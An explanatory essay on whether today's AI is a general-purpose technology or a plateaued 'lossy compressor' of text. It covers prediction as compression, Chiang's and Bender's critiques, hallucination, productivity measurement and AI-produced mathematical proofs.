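# Whether current AI is a general-purpose technology or has reached a capability plateau

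## What the dispute is about

Large language models are computer programs that produce text in reply to text. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, hundreds of millions of people have used them to write, translate, look things up and program. Writers disagree about what kind of technology these models are. Some claim that today's AI is a lossy compressor of existing text, meaning that it holds a shrunken, approximate copy of what people have already written. On this view, it summarises well but has little room to improve and will change little. Others claim that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity or the computer, which will keep improving and spread into most kinds of work. Anyone who forecasts growth, jobs or the abilities of AI in 2030 has to favour one claim over the other, because the first implies a future close to the present and the second implies decades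 of change.

Each position combines several claims. The position that current AI is a general-purpose technology covers how developers build the models, what the models can do, and how they will affect the economy, and a reader could accept the first part and reject the rest. Much of the dispute comes from words whose meaning shifts between these parts, especially "capability" and "productivity".

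### How developers make the models

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers train it to predict the next token in a text, usually a word or part of one. Given the words "The train leaves at", the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, perhaps 20% to "noon" and almost zero to "purple". To write a sentence, the surrounding program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

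Pretraining is the first and broadest stage of training. The developer runs an enormous body of text through the network, compares each prediction with the token that actually came next, and adjusts the weights to make that token slightly more probable. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 independent experts wrote for policymakers, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which continues text fluently but does not reliably answer questions; given one exam question, it may well write a second. The compression argument applies most naturally to this stage, since a network that predicts text well has stored the regularities of that text in far less space than the text itself.

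Post-training covers everything afterwards. Developers show the model examples of good answers, and they use reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts and the training procedure makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The scores can come from people who say which of two answers they prefer, or from an automatic check, such as whether a sum is right or a program passes its tests. An automatic check rewards a correct result whether or not it resembles anything a person wrote. Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a paper for the OECD (an organisation of mostly rich countries), describe this as a clear departure from training a model to predict the next word. People disagree about whether the compression argument still applies to models trained this way.

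Reasoning models are one product of that second kind of scoring. They work through a problem in many steps before answering, which takes more computing power per use. The *International AI Safety Report* illustrates the difference with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives up high until someone grinds it, and stays dry until someone drowns it. A model without the intermediate steps answered "a sugar cube" and then gave a justification for every line. A reasoning model listed a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, compared each with the clues, and chose the coffee bean.

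An agent is a model that acts over many steps with tools such as a web browser or a code editor. *“La gran mentira” de la IA* (2026), a column on the Argentine news site Infobae, compares the model to an expert locked in a room who can only pass notes under the door. An ordinary program on the other side, called the harness or scaffolding, reads each note, carries out the errand and decides what information goes back in. The model and the harness together make up the agent. An agent can therefore improve because its developer trained a better model or because somebody wrote a better harness, and people who disagree about progress often disagree about which of these happened.

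"Capability" means the range of tasks an AI system can complete, and how reliably, when somebody sets it up competently, whether or not anyone uses it that way. A statement about capability is incomplete unless it names the harness, because the same model can score very differently in two different ones. Capability also has several dimensions. The *International AI Safety Report* calls systems "jagged" when they do well on hard tests but fail at some basic tasks. Hobbs and colleagues track nine separate abilities, from language and problem solving to the handling of physical objects, each on a five-level scale, and one variant of their scenarios is called "Digital-Only AI". Writers who report that AI has stalled or is advancing rapidly should say which ability they mean.

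### The two labels

A general-purpose technology is one that people use across most of the economy, that keeps improving, and that prompts further inventions. Electricity is the standard example. Nearly every industry adopted it, generators and motors became better and cheaper for decades, and it made new goods possible, such as the domestic refrigerator. Ali Zeytoon-Nejad's *AI and the Economy* (2026) also lists the steam engine, the internal combustion engine, the computer, the internet and AI. (Economists shorten the term to GPT, which is easily confused with OpenAI's models of that name.) The term describes a technology's role and doesn't imply anything about speed. Whether AI meets the formal criteria depends on evidence about how people use it.

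A capability plateau is a state in which new AI models stop being substantially more capable than earlier ones, despite more money and effort. A halt caused by investors withdrawing funding would not count, because it would not show that the methods had reached their limit. Hobbs and colleagues describe a plateau in a scenario called "Progress Stalls", in which the AI systems of 2030 quickly do tasks that take people hours, but still make things up and need detailed instructions and checking. In the scenario, firms continue to adopt these systems and build products on them.

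Writers often confuse a plateau with diminishing returns, which is a weaker condition. Returns diminish when each extra billion dollars buys less improvement than the one before. Ability can still rise for years if the spending continues or developers find another way to improve. The Infobae column reports that Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has held since 2017 that computing power, data and length of training matter more than clever new methods. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, arguing against that sort of view in *CONFIRMED*, restated a warning that improvement from adding data and computing power, without fundamental changes of design, "would not continue forever". That warning could be true even if there is no plateau.

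The labels "general-purpose technology" and "capability plateau" are more compatible than the argument suggests. They conflict only over whether AI will keep improving, and even there only partly. If no developer ever trained a more capable model than today's best, engineers could still make that model cheaper, faster and easier to fit into a hospital's records system, so it would keep improving in the sense that matters to a hospital. A plateau would count heavily against the prediction that AI will soon do everything, but much less against the comparison with electricity.

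### Two measures of productivity

To judge whether a technology has changed the economy, economists mostly look at productivity, the ratio of what an economy produces to what it uses up in producing it. Chad Syverson, a University of Chicago economist, wrote in 2026 for the Economic Innovation Group that productivity growth sets the "speed limit" on growth in material living standards. He calculates that output per person would be 7 per cent higher after a decade if productivity grew by 2.2 per cent a year than if it grew by 1.5 per cent.

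Labour productivity is output per hour worked. If a translation office's staff work 400 hours a week in total and translate 800 pages, their labour productivity is two pages an hour. If a year later they translate 880 pages in the same number of hours, it has risen by 10 per cent, to 2.2 pages an hour.

Total factor productivity is output per unit of labour and capital combined, where capital means equipment, buildings and software. It rises when the same inputs yield more. Suppose the translators reached 880 pages partly because the office bought 20 per cent more equipment and software. To add hours and machines together, economists weight the growth of each by its share of income. Say 70 per cent of what the office earns goes to the staff and 30 per cent to the owners of the capital:

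growth in combined inputs = 0.7 × 0% + 0.3 × 20% = 6%

growth in total factor productivity ≈ 10% − 6% = 4%

The staff produce 10 per cent more per hour, but more than half of that gain comes from giving them more capital to work with. The difference between labour productivity and total factor productivity matters for AI in particular, because the technology comes with very heavy spending on chips and data centres. A country could raise its labour productivity for some years just by adding capital, while total factor productivity hardly changed.

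### Three separate questions

The dispute separates into three questions: whether AI capability is still rising, whether the technology is useful across many kinds of work, and whether it is changing the economy. Tests of models bear on the first, studies of people and firms at work on the second, and national accounts on the third. Careful forecasters keep at least some of these questions apart. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030*, for instance, treats the pace of technical advance and the breadth of adoption as separate uncertainties.

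Whether AI is a general-purpose technology and whether its capabilities have plateaued are separate questions, and any combination of answers is possible. A technology can stop improving and still transform industry. The shipping container has changed little since standards bodies fixed its dimensions around 1970, but over the following decades it transformed ports, freight and the geography of manufacturing because firms reorganised and adapted their cranes, ships and ports to it. Something similar could happen with AI in the "Progress Stalls" scenario, where firms continue to adopt existing systems.

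A technology can also improve fast while few organisations use it well. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, base their position on this possibility. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) divides the path from laboratory to social effect into four stages: developers make a more capable model, companies turn it into products, individuals learn to use the products, and organisations and laws adapt. Each stage has its own limits on speed, and a better model eases only some of them. Narayanan and Kapoor's example from outside AI is air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the drawbacks of not modernising are obvious.

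Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to be slow even if capability advances rapidly, so neither a weak release nor a breakthrough should change their forecast much. When interest in their work surged after OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025 and disappointed many users, they objected to the new support. Their critics can reasonably reply that some other observation must then be able to count against the forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor do offer one, conceding that they are more likely to be wrong if AI systems come to improve themselves.

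AI can also be useful without producing economic gains. Narayanan and Kapoor point to legal services, where competition is so strong that faster work may only feed an arms race. If AI lets both sides in a lawsuit file twice as many documents, the lawyers may find it indispensable while their clients are no better off.

Building data centres adds to national output as soon as construction begins, before anyone knows whether the models they run will be profitable. A financial crash would be just as ambiguous. British investors lost fortunes on railway shares in the 1840s, but the railways remained and carried the country's freight. Falling share prices today would show that investors had paid or borrowed too much, but not whether models are still improving or whether they are useful.

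### Who holds what

The best-known names in the argument are mostly answering different questions.

The comparison to compression comes from the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang's *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web* (2023), which asked how useful a blurry copy is to people who still have the original. The linguist Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two other colleagues argue in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021) that a language model strings words together according to probability, without any reference to meaning. Marcus, a long-standing critic of relying on neural networks alone, now contends that companies have been propping up their models with conventional software since late 2023. In *The great Generative AI unraveling* (2026), he argues that even if the systems are improving, they may not improve fast enough to justify the trillions of dollars invested.

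Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and expect it to have profound effects. They dispute only the speed. People often group them with these three, which they say is wrong. *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* extended their view to programming in June 2026.

Among the economists, Daron Acemoglu of MIT, who shared the 2024 Nobel prize, is the best-known advocate of a low estimate. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he estimated that AI would add less than 1 per cent to total factor productivity over ten years. Syverson considers AI "plausibly the newest general purpose technology" and thinks it too early to say how much it has done for productivity so far. Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford, who worked on the productivity J-curve with Syverson and Daniel Rock, expects large gains. He holds that official figures understate a new technology's contribution in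 its early years, while firms are still retraining staff and redesigning procedures.

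## How language models compress text, and the argument that they only summarise

Predicting text and compressing it are the same task, so a developer who trains a network to predict the next token is also training a compressor. People on all sides of the dispute accept this mathematics, which is behind the phrase "lossy compressor", but they disagree about what follows from it.

### Why prediction is compression

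The cost of a message is the number of bits, zeros and ones, that it takes to write it down. One bit is enough to tell someone which of two equally probable things happened, and two bits are enough for four. A good code gives short descriptions to common events and long ones to rare events. In the best possible code, a token to which the model gives probability p costs

−log2(p) bits

so a token with a probability of 1 costs nothing, and one with a probability of 1 in 1,024 costs ten bits.

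Suppose a text has four tokens. As the model reaches each one, it gives the token that actually comes next the probability in the second column:

| Token | Probability | Cost in bits | Probability of the text so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 2 | 1/8 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/16 |
| 4 | 1/8 | 3 | 1/128 |

The text costs 7 bits, or 1.75 bits per token. That average is the model's log-perplexity on this text. Cross-entropy is another name for it, and so is pretraining loss, when developers measure it on text the model has not seen; the loss figures that OpenAI published for its base models in November 2026 are of this kind. Perplexity itself is 2 raised to the average, here 2^1.75, or about 3.4. Predicting this text was as hard for the model as picking each time from 3.4 equally probable tokens. A program with no knowledge of language, spreading its guess evenly over a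 vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, would pay about 15.6 bits for every token and have a perplexity of 50,000. (Many papers use natural logarithms, which turn 1.75 bits into 1.21 "nats" but leave the perplexity unchanged.)

Arithmetic coding, a technique from the 1970s, uses these probabilities to encode the text as a file. The encoder divides the range from 0 to 1 among all possible first tokens, giving each a stretch as wide as its probability. It keeps the stretch for the actual first token, divides that among all possible second tokens, and continues in the same way to the end of the text. After the four tokens above, the remaining stretch is 1/128 wide, and specifying a number inside it takes about seven binary digits. The receiver runs the same model, repeats the divisions, and recovers the text exactly by checking which stretch contains the number at each step. The overhead is a bit or two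 for the whole text, whatever its length, so the size of the file depends almost entirely on how well the model predicts, as *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains.

Pretraining reduces the number of bits needed to encode the training text using the model's predictions, so it amounts to a search for the best compressor the network can become. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) tested how well language models compress data. It paired arithmetic coding with several models, including Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion weights, and compared them with ordinary compression programs on three one-gigabyte files of English Wikipedia, patches of greyscale photographs, and recorded speech. Chinchilla shrank the Wikipedia file to 8.3 per cent of its original size, compared with 32.3 per cent for the common program gzip. Chinchilla's training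 data included Wikipedia, which may explain some of its lead.

The images and the speech are better evidence, because Chinchilla's training data was text. It still cut the images to 48.0 per cent of their original size, against 58.5 for PNG, a format designed for images, and the speech to 21.0 per cent, against about 30 for the audio format FLAC. (The abstract gives lower figures for Chinchilla, 43.4 and 16.4, but the ranking is the same.) Its weights did not change during the test, but it adapted to each patch of image or sound from the opening bytes, and its predictions improved as the patch went on. A tiny model trained only on Wikipedia lacked this flexibility. It compressed Wikipedia about as well as gzip did, but nearly doubled the size of the image file.

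These percentages exclude the size of the model. Chinchilla's weights take up 140 gigabytes, and anyone who wants to decompress the file needs them. With the weights included, the one-gigabyte Wikipedia file grows to 14,008 per cent of its original size. Delétang and colleagues estimate that a model this large would reduce the total size only on terabytes of data. Chinchilla is therefore impractical for storing one encyclopaedia and makes sense only as a general predictor.

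### Why the model's own copy is lossy

All of that compression is lossless. Arithmetic coding recovers every character because the compressed file stores whatever the model failed to predict. People who call a language model a lossy compressor mean that the model without that file is a reduced copy of its training text. How much of the text is lost depends on how much the weights can hold.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how much a model can store by training small models on random sequences of tokens. Random sequences contain no patterns, so a model can get better at predicting them only by storing them. The amount stored rose with more training data, then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. Estimates vary with the method. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) draws a range of 2 to 4 bits from earlier work, and *How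 Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only about 0.8 bits in a set-up with random labels.

Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens of training data, which makes the comparison easy:

capacity: 8 billion weights × 3.6 bits = 28.8 billion bits (3.6 gigabytes)

capacity per training token: 28.8 billion ÷ 15 trillion ≈ 0.002 bits

Chinchilla compresses Wikipedia to about two-thirds of a bit per character. At that rate, a token of three or four characters takes at least 2 bits, so an exact copy of the 15 trillion training tokens would take at least 30 trillion bits, about a thousand times what the weights can hold. The gap is so large that it hardly matters whether the true capacity is 3.6 bits per weight or 0.8. The model must have discarded nearly all the detail in its training text.

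Although language models compress text on average, they can retain some of it whole. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* cites research in which people extracted personal information from models' training data, more easily from larger models than smaller ones.

A model's behaviour once its weights are full matters more to the dispute. Morris and colleagues repeated the experiment with real web text, which contains patterns to learn. Memorisation of individual passages rose until the weights were full. With still more data it fell, and prediction of unseen text began to improve. Their explanation is that a model with no space to store passages one by one has to store what they have in common. With enough data, the models completed passages from the training set no more often than unseen ones, so even an exact completion was no longer evidence of copying. The largest model in the study had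 only 1.5 billion weights, so applying the result to today's systems is an extrapolation, though it is consistent with the arithmetic above.

Some researchers therefore use "lossy compression" as a neutral account of how models learn. An MP3 file leaves out frequencies that people can't hear. Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning is Forgetting*, argue that pretraining likewise leaves out whatever doesn't help to predict the text ahead. They estimated how much a model's internal state reveals about the coming text and divided it by how much the state reveals about the text already read. An ideal compressor would score 1. In the 7-billion-weight model they followed through pretraining, the state first gained information and then slowly lost some of it, moving towards the ideal. Across six families of open models, those closer to the ideal tended to do better on benchmarks. Most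 of these estimates are crude because they consider one token of context at a time, while the models read thousands, so the correlation is more informative than the exact scores.

### Chiang's argument

Chiang wrote in February 2023, before any of these measurements, and reasoned from a thought experiment. Someone is about to lose the internet for good and wants to keep a copy of the Web on a server with 1 per cent of the necessary space, so the compression has to be lossy. (The model in the calculation above has a capacity of less than a ten-thousandth of its raw training text, so its compression had to be far more drastic.) Chiang's argument then runs roughly as follows.

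1. A language model is much smaller than the text it learned from, so it keeps statistical regularities and loses the wording.
2. Its answers are therefore reconstructions, which fill gaps by interpolation, that is, by estimating what is missing from what lies on either side.
3. Some reconstructions restate the source correctly and some are fabrications. Both come out as fluent prose, so a reader can tell them apart only by going back to the source.
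4. Readers take the rewording for understanding, when it is a by-product of the loss.
5. People still have the source.

The conclusion is that such a model has little to offer anyone who wants to find something out or write something original.

The evidence for the third step is a photocopier error. In 2013 a German construction company copied the floor plan of a house whose rooms measured 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square metres, and in the copy all three were labelled 14.13. The Xerox machine saved space by storing similar-looking patches of an image once and reusing them, and its software had used one label for all three rooms. Because the wrong labels were sharp, the error was harder to notice than a smudge would have been. Chiang regards a chatbot's invented facts, or "hallucinations", as errors of the same kind, and thinks we should expect them from a system that has discarded 99 per cent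 of the original.

The fourth step of the argument is that a lossless ChatGPT would answer every question with a word-for-word quotation from a web page, and people would think of it as a slightly better search engine. Teachers learn to distrust pupils who recite and to credit pupils who use their own words, and a program that paraphrases because it can't quote exactly gets the same credit.

Lance Fortnow, a computer scientist, replied a week later in *Blurry JPEG or Frozen Concentrate* (2023), on the blog Computational Complexity. A JPEG tries to recreate one particular picture. A chatbot asked to explain a topic has no need to recreate the existing Wikipedia article, since many other articles would do as well. Fortnow compares training to making orange-juice concentrate: it removes the randomness from human writing as a factory removes water, and generating text puts some randomness back.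 The formal version uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given text. For an article x, that length splits into two parts:

K(x) ≈ |p| + log m

Here p is a program that describes a set of suitable articles, |p| is its length, and log m is the number of bits needed to pick x from the set's m members. The ideal chatbot keeps p and picks a member at random.

This answers the complaint about wording, since the exact words of an article mostly belong in the log m part and losing them does little harm. It is a much weaker answer for facts. A reader cannot recover the area of a room or the date of a treaty by filling in random details, and a model that treats facts this way will make errors like printing 14.13 as the area of three different rooms. Fortnow concedes that no algorithm can find the ideal p in general and that real systems will make mistakes. Chiang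 had already made the same distinction, between blurriness that restates and blurriness that fabricates, and said it was unclear whether engineers could keep the first without the second.

Another reply is that the model is a simulator. It has learned from its training text how documents and conversations tend to go, and it continues whatever opening a user supplies. The helpful assistant is one of many characters it can produce, which would explain why early chatbots sometimes failed a word problem and then solved it when told to play an algebra teacher. On this view, saying that a model "just" predicts text is like saying that physics "just" predicts the next state of the universe. The comparison is a good objection to the word "just", but it doesn't show how accurate the simulation is. Cosma Shalizi, a statistician, gives a plainer account of the same behaviour in *On Feral Library Card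 Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions* (2025). In his account, the model samples text that would probably follow the prompt, so a prompt to act as an agent produces the sort of text that follows a description of an agent.

Chiang's essay itself contains the strongest reply to his argument. The best way to compress a file of a million worked sums is to work out the rules of arithmetic and store a calculator, which can reproduce every sum in the file and do any other sum too. Similarly, a compressor that has the law relating force, mass and acceleration can drop many words from pages about physics. Compressing text far enough therefore rewards something that looks like understanding. Chiang accepts this, but argues that it had not happened. GPT-3, the 2020 model behind the first ChatGPT, could add two-digit numbers but got only 10 per cent of five-digit sums right, and its errors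 suggested that it wasn't carrying the 1. Most of its correct answers were nowhere on the Web, so it wasn't reciting them. It had learned an approximation of arithmetic that became less accurate as the numbers grew.

The argument therefore depends on a measurement of one model, and that measurement is long out of date. Language models have since proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades. The mathematics of compression implies only that a model keeps whatever helps it encode its text in fewer bits, which can include more than surface regularities. Researchers have to test models to find out how far beyond the surface their learning goes.

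Chiang said he would give up the analogy if models' output became as good as their input, so that new models could be trained on it without the loss that comes from resaving a JPEG. He suspected that this would take a major breakthrough. Reinforcement learning with automatic checks partly meets the condition, because it trains a model on its own successful attempts, though the checks add information that the model's output lacked. In programming and mathematics, where a machine can run the tests or verify the proof, a model trained this way can produce better output than it did before. Where no such check exists, as with a biography or a legal opinion, Chiang's worry that quality will fall with each round of training still applies.

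### Parrots

Bender and her co-authors reached a similar description two years before Chiang, by considering meaning instead of storage. They argued that language pairs forms with meanings, and that a language model can't learn the meanings because its training data contain only forms. People write to convey something, with some idea of who will read it. Readers expect this of every text, so they supply the missing intention themselves when they read a model's output. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* reprints an example in which GPT-3, prompted with a few questions about a Russian mercenary group, produced a career history of the group's leader. The history reads like a researcher's work, although nobody can vouch for the dates, ranks and postings that fill it.

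The claim is about what a model lacks, not which tasks it can complete, so a model that passed every examination would not refute it, and it can't be used to predict which examinations a model will fail. Bender and her co-authors did cite experiments in which researchers removed accidental clues from tests of language understanding and found that the models had relied on them. Those experiments used models from around 2019, so they provide little evidence about systems that write working programs.

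"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" compared language models to parrots but expected them to have large effects, most of them bad. It warned that models would repeat and amplify the prejudices in their training text, and that extremists could use them to fill recruitment forums with imaginary sympathisers. It also warned against trusting fluent output, citing a case in which Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after translation software turned his Facebook greeting, "good morning" in Arabic, into "attack them" in Hebrew.

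### Whether a summariser can change much

The claim that today's AI will change little also depends on the premise that a tool for condensing existing information can't matter much while the original remains available. Chiang takes this for granted in his closing question about the blurry copy.

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Shalizi and James Evans accept Chiang's description of large models as "lossy JPEGs" of their training data but reject the premise that this makes them unimportant. They point out that much of modern society relies on lossy summaries. A market price condenses a great deal of detail about who can make a thing and who wants it, and buyers act on the price without learning that detail. An election result similarly summarises opinion, and gross domestic product summarises an economy. These summaries are valuable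 because no one could read all the underlying facts. Farrell and colleagues conclude that models have greater potential impact when seen as cultural technologies, like print, markets and bureaucracies.

A summary can also reorganise the thing it summarises. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), Farrell and Shalizi give the example of the grain trade in nineteenth-century Chicago. Merchants sorted wheat into a few broad grades so that buyers could trade it without inspecting it, which made a national market possible. The grades also let grain elevator owners blend good wheat with poor until the mixture just qualified for a better grade, at the farmers' expense. The farmers had trouble organising against a rule that looked merely technical.

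So the claim that language models only summarise doesn't imply that they will change little, or that they will change a lot. Print and markets transformed societies, but Farrell and colleagues mention Wikipedia as a new cultural technology whose effects may have been limited. They also share some of Chiang's doubts about the models. They note that a model fitted to do well on average will be most accurate in the situations most common in its training data and least accurate in rare or new ones. Shalizi traces this to smoothing, in which a model treats different-looking contexts as alike. Smoothing loses distinctions, but it also lets a model reply sensibly to a prompt that appears nowhere in its training text. He expects models to put "stored and accumulated intellect" within reach, meaning the templates and conventions of many traditions, but not creative intelligence. That forecast fits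 pretraining better than reinforcement learning, which deliberately moves a model away from the distribution of its training text.

The part of Chiang's argument that still holds concerns the time it takes to check a summary. A summary saves effort only if reading and verifying it takes less time than consulting the source. A blurry copy of a floor plan is worthless because the original is at hand and a wrong digit is a serious error. But a summary can save effort for someone who wants the gist of forty reports in a foreign language. The effort saved also depends on who else does the checking. Readers of print came to rely on editors, peer review and libel law, and people who deal in markets came to rely on deposit insurance and securities regulators. Farrell and colleagues stress that all of these took sustained effort by people inside and outside the trades concerned.

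## Whether models trained by compression can produce new results

If a language model is only a lossy summary of existing text, it should restate common knowledge well, make mistakes on facts that the text seldom mentions, and discover nothing that isn't already written down. *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?* (2026), from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel saying in April 2025 that models had memorised basically every known fact and, as far as he knew, had not made a single discovery. The prediction about rare facts still holds, but the one about discoveries failed during 2026, most clearly in mathematics.

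### Errors on rarely stated facts

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Adam Tauman Kalai and colleagues, begins with a question about Kalai's birthday. DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model at the time, gave three different wrong dates in three attempts, although it had been told to answer only if it knew the date. Three popular chatbots also gave wrong answers when asked for the title and year of Kalai's dissertation.

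Kalai and colleagues explain such errors by comparing text generation to an easier task, telling true statements from plausible false ones. Any model that generates text can be used as a classifier for this task by counting a statement as true when the model gives it a high enough probability. They prove that a base model's error rate when generating text is at least roughly twice this classifier's error rate. So where true and false statements are hard to tell apart, the model will generate some false ones, even if its training text contains no mistakes.

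Birthdays are the extreme case, since nothing else about a person hints at the date. The number of facts that appear only once in a body of text can be used to estimate how many are missing from it. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthday questions wrong. In ordinary prose, "was born on" is followed by a date and almost never by "I don't know", so a network that compresses prose well will supply a date.

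Post-training could teach a model to decline to answer when it is unsure. But most benchmarks score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer, so a model that guesses scores higher. OpenAI, where Kalai works, compared two of its 2025 models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The model o4-mini declined 1 per cent of them, answered 24 per cent correctly and got 75 per cent wrong. GPT-5-thinking-mini declined 52 per cent, answered 22 per cent correctly and got 26 per cent wrong. It made fewer errors almost entirely because it guessed less often.

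Kalai and Santosh Vempala's 2024 mathematical framework counts a statement as a fact if it belongs to the distribution of documents behind the training text, and as a hallucination if it doesn't. *Innovation* (2026) points out that, by this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that isn't in Wikipedia. A correct proof of an open conjecture would therefore count as a hallucination, just like an invented date of birth. The definition is a deliberate simplification, but it shows that distinguishing a discovery from a fabrication requires something beyond the training text.

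Early in 2026, models working on research mathematics still needed people to check their proofs. Eleven mathematicians had set a test called First Proof, made up of ten problems with unpublished solutions. Public models, including GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think, produced a confident proof for every problem, but only two were correct, according to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*.

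Some apparent discoveries had also turned out not to be new. According to Spektrum's *KI-Beweis*, OpenAI staff announced in November 2025 that GPT-5 had solved ten problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. But the model had searched the web and reproduced solutions that specialists had overlooked. Days later the company Harmonic announced that its model had solved another Erdős problem. Erdős had left out a condition when he stated that problem, and the version the model solved followed from a known theorem.

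### The exponent of matrix multiplication

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Erdős had made in 1946. He had asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians believed that no arrangement could do much better than a square grid, where the number of pairs is n raised to an exponent that falls towards 1 as n grows. OpenAI published a proof that, for infinitely many values of n, some arrangement has at least n^(1+δ) such pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. Will Sawin of Princeton then showed that δ can be 0.014.

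Matrix multiplication is a still better test of the summarising view, because it has a long literature with a clear favourite answer. A matrix is a grid of numbers. The school method for multiplying two grids with n rows and n columns fills in n² entries at a cost of n products each, or n³ in total. In 1969 Volker Strassen found that two 2 × 2 matrices need only seven products instead of eight. The trick also works on blocks. A program can cut each large matrix into four blocks, combine them with seven block products, and repeat the trick inside every block. Each halving of the size then multiplies the work by 7 instead of 8:

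number of products = 7^(log2 n) = n^(log2 7) ≈ n^2.807

For matrices with 1,024 rows and columns, this takes 282,475,249 multiplications instead of 1,073,741,824, according to Xataka's *Hemos pasado 57 años buscando el 'santo grial' de las multiplicaciones*.

The exponent of matrix multiplication is the lowest power of n that the number of steps needed to multiply two n × n matrices can approach as n grows. Researchers had lowered the best known value to 2.3755 by 1990, and then progress nearly stopped. METR counts six improvements after 2010, which lowered it by 0.0024, to about 2.371. The exponent cannot be below 2, because a program must write out all n² entries of the answer. Many researchers expected it to be exactly 2, and Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (2021) describes "exponent two" as their goal.

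In October 2026 OpenAI released a method, found by an internal model, that lowers the exponent to 9/4, or 2.25. That drop was about fifty times as large as the six previous improvements combined. Further work showed that this method could go no lower, and on 24 November OpenAI published a proof that no method can bring the exponent below 9/4.

*OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* (Kasanmascheff) outlines the proof, which is by contradiction. The proof starts with a network of simple operations that checks whether a list contains a repeated item by sorting the list and comparing neighbours. If some method multiplied matrices with an exponent below 9/4, it would provide algebraic identities for folding many of these networks, each working on its own list, into one much smaller network. The folded network would fall below the already known lower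 limit on the size of any network that does this checking, so no such method can exist.

Multiplying two n × n matrices takes at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, even if additions are not counted. For 1,024 × 1,024 matrices, that is about 3 million, compared with 282 million for Strassen's method and 1 million entries in the answer. Scott Aaronson, a complexity theorist at the University of Texas at Austin, was more surprised by a proof of any exponent above 2 than by the value 2.25. The result describes a limit, so it will not make computers faster. Nobody has yet found a practical case in which the October method beats existing ones.

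A system that filled gaps by interpolating between existing texts would have settled on 2, the answer the literature favoured. The May disproof also went against common belief, as did the disproofs of the exponential time hypothesis that OpenAI and Anthropic announced. The hypothesis holds that computers can solve certain problems only by trying nearly every possible answer, and the Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* reports that hundreds of studies rely on it. Opinion on the hypothesis was less uniform, and Ryan Williams of MIT had publicly doubted it for years.

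### Two more proofs, and what Lean establishes

On 23 November Anthropic and then OpenAI published separate proofs that VP ≠ VNP. Leslie Valiant posed this algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem in 1979. For a matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger matrices both are sums of a huge number of products, but the determinant's minus signs let a program compute it by a shortcut. VP ≠ VNP means that the permanent has no comparable shortcut. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* reports that three independent checking programs accepted Anthropic's proof.

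Three days earlier Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a statement from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. According to *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis*, he worked on it with Claude, Anthropic's model, for about six weeks. He chose the approach, and by the end Claude was far ahead of him. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean code.

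Lean is a programming language for writing proofs as code, and its checker confirms that each step follows logically from earlier ones. A proof that passes proves only what the code states, so people still have to confirm that the code states the intended theorem and adds no hidden assumptions. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the organisations behind Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, made both checks within a day for the Riemann hypothesis proof. Two tools matched the theorem against Mathlib's own statement of the hypothesis, and separate checkers then validated the proof. These checks do not show whether the ideas are new or whether anyone understands the argument, and Alpöge says he does not yet understand all of it.

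For the matrix exponent, the Lean version covers only methods without division, while OpenAI's paper also allows division. The difference is small because Strassen proved in 1973 that division doesn't significantly reduce the work in such calculations with real or complex numbers.

### How training goes beyond existing text

In mathematics, a proof checker such as Lean can supply the automatic check for reinforcement learning. According to Dong-Ilbo's *AI, 수학 ‘100년 난제’ 해법 제시… 연구 조력자서 탐구자 진화* (2025), Google DeepMind researchers translated about 80 million mathematical statements into Lean and had their system AlphaProof try to prove them. Because Lean checked its proofs, AlphaProof did not need a human proof of each statement to imitate. On a hard problem, it also generates millions of variants and practises on those. AlphaProof solved three of the six problems from the 2024 International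 Mathematical Olympiad, and AlphaGeometry 2, a separate DeepMind system, solved a fourth.

DeepMind's AlphaEvolve relies on search. A language model writes many programs, an automatic scorer runs them, and the best tenth become the starting point for the next round. This repeats for tens of thousands of rounds. Across 67 problems, AlphaEvolve rediscovered the best known answer on most and found a better one on some.

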